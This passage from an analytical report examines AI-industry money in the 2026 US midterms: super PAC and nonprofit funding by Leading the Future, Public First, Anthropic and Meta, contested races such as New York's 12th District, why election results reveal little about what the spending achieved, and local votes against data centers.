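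The full sum is probably larger. By April 2026 Leading the Future put the total for itself and its affiliates at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money given to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had about $50 million on hand in August. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this violates disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

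The opposing network, Public First, also has Public First Action, a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Anthropic gave it $20 million in early 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, though many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election advertising.

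The gift could still help candidates indirectly. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a nonprofit of this type must spend less than half its money on campaigning for or against candidates. Each dollar of Anthropic's money that it spends on public education therefore lets it spend almost a dollar from other donors on campaigning. Public education can also closely resemble campaigning. In one advertisement, Public First Action said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards".

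Anthropic's employees had also given about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs by late June, including $1 million from Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI employees donated too, so some OpenAI staff gave money to counter a network that their company's president had funded.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
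|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation; one national law overriding state ones | Stronger safeguards |
| Raised, from federal filings (Citation Needed) | $80.8 million | $12.9 million by late June |
| Raised, by the groups' own account (Axios) | More than $140 million by April, with affiliates | More than $80 million by the end of June |
| Spent on races, from federal filings (Citation Needed) | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races by late June |

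Public First Action says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Public First's filings show more spending than income by June, probably because committees must report large ad purchases within a day or two but can report donations much later.

Meta concentrated on state elections. It put $65 million into four super PACs, starting in Texas, where it was building three data centers, and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. State legislatures were a sensible target because Meta disliked state AI laws and Congress had failed to override them.

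Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits tied to the industry. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk alone had given Republicans at least $276 million since July. Estimates of AI money usually leave Musk out because he gave to help a party, even though he runs an AI lab.

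### China in the advertisements

Some of the industry's campaign messages invoked China without explaining its connection to AI policy. Before the March primary in Texas, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate ran an advertisement calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" who supported technology investment to "defeat China". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement did not mention AI explicitly. Quartz (2025) quoted the strategist who ran one of Meta's super PACs as saying the group wanted state legislators who would not "cede" the country's technological future "to global adversaries".

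Build American AI reportedly paid social media influencers to praise American AI and warn that China's progress could threaten jobs, privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. That message supports the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that safety rules would cause one. A viewer convinced by it might reasonably ask Congress for tighter chip controls, which Nvidia opposes.

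Other ads were about domestic politics. In Kansas, a conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI but warned that politicians like Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group's candidate, Senator Roger Marshall, lost his seat.

### Races that drew money from both camps

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, nearly all its spending against candidates. Groups that favored regulation spent $19 million to help him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Stan attributes about $15 million to Public First alone.

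Bores, whom the industry's donors had opposed, finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. On election night, he told supporters that he would not take his cues from either company.

The race in North Carolina's 1st District was much cheaper. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary, which she won. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists seeking stronger AI rules, then spent $612,000 against her in the general election. Her Democratic opponent, Don Davis, kept his seat, according to Molly White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

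Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other general election candidate. Published counts of the AI money supporting her range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

Public First had mixed results too. It spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help Republican Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, but he lost in November even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their favor.

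### Why the results say little about the spending

A super PAC can have a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, claimed wins in about 92% of its 2026 races. Molly White found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

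Losses are just as hard to interpret. The effect of spending is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

effect = candidate's vote with the spending − candidate's vote without the spending

Election returns don't show how the candidates would have done without the AI money. In New York, Lasher was already expected to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Bores might have lost even without Leading the Future's attacks, or he might have lost by more without Public First's help. In South Carolina, Graham ran as a Republican in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so she could have lost even if the AI money gained her votes.

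A better test would be to run advertisements in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with votes elsewhere. That would still miss any effect on politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send politicians a signal. The signal from Leading the Future was that anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Lasher was apparently not deterred, but nobody can count the legislators who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill.

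Some industry leaders lost confidence in the strategy before the election. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. He reports that campaign finance and industry observers thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. Spending on safe seats is also a cheap way to win the gratitude of someone sure to be in Congress, so the pattern might have been similar if AI had been popular. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million, so it did not lack money.

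### The votes on data centers

Voters had a more direct say on AI in the November 3 local ballot measures on data centers. Stan reports that CNBC counted 41 of these measures in ten states and that the industry lost 40. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

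The industry had anticipated the problem. In August, Build American AI announced a multimillion-dollar campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin to argue that the country needed data centers to lead the world in AI. Leading the Future added a super PAC for candidates who supported data centers, and the new PAC began advertising in mid-October.

Forty losses out of 41 is weak evidence of support for a freeze. Capital B, a nonprofit news organization, reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. A freeze on training would not solve those problems, because companies would still need data centers to run the models they already sell. Blocking a data center in one town also does not stop a company from training a model, because it can build elsewhere.

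Voters also did not have to choose between caution and staying ahead of China. A hawk who wants America to build more computing power than China can still vote against a noisy data center near home. Support for blocking data centers also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a local ban lost its majority when the alternative included safety requirements for AI.

The places that voted were also unrepresentative of the country. These measures usually reach the ballot because local people have already organized against a project, so the results overstate opposition in towns where nobody has proposed one.

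The votes could still affect the race with China. Much of the United States' advantage comes from having far more computing power, which will grow more slowly if enough towns refuse data centers. American labs might then lose some of their lead because of concerns about electricity bills, even though neither Congress nor voters had decided to slow AI down.
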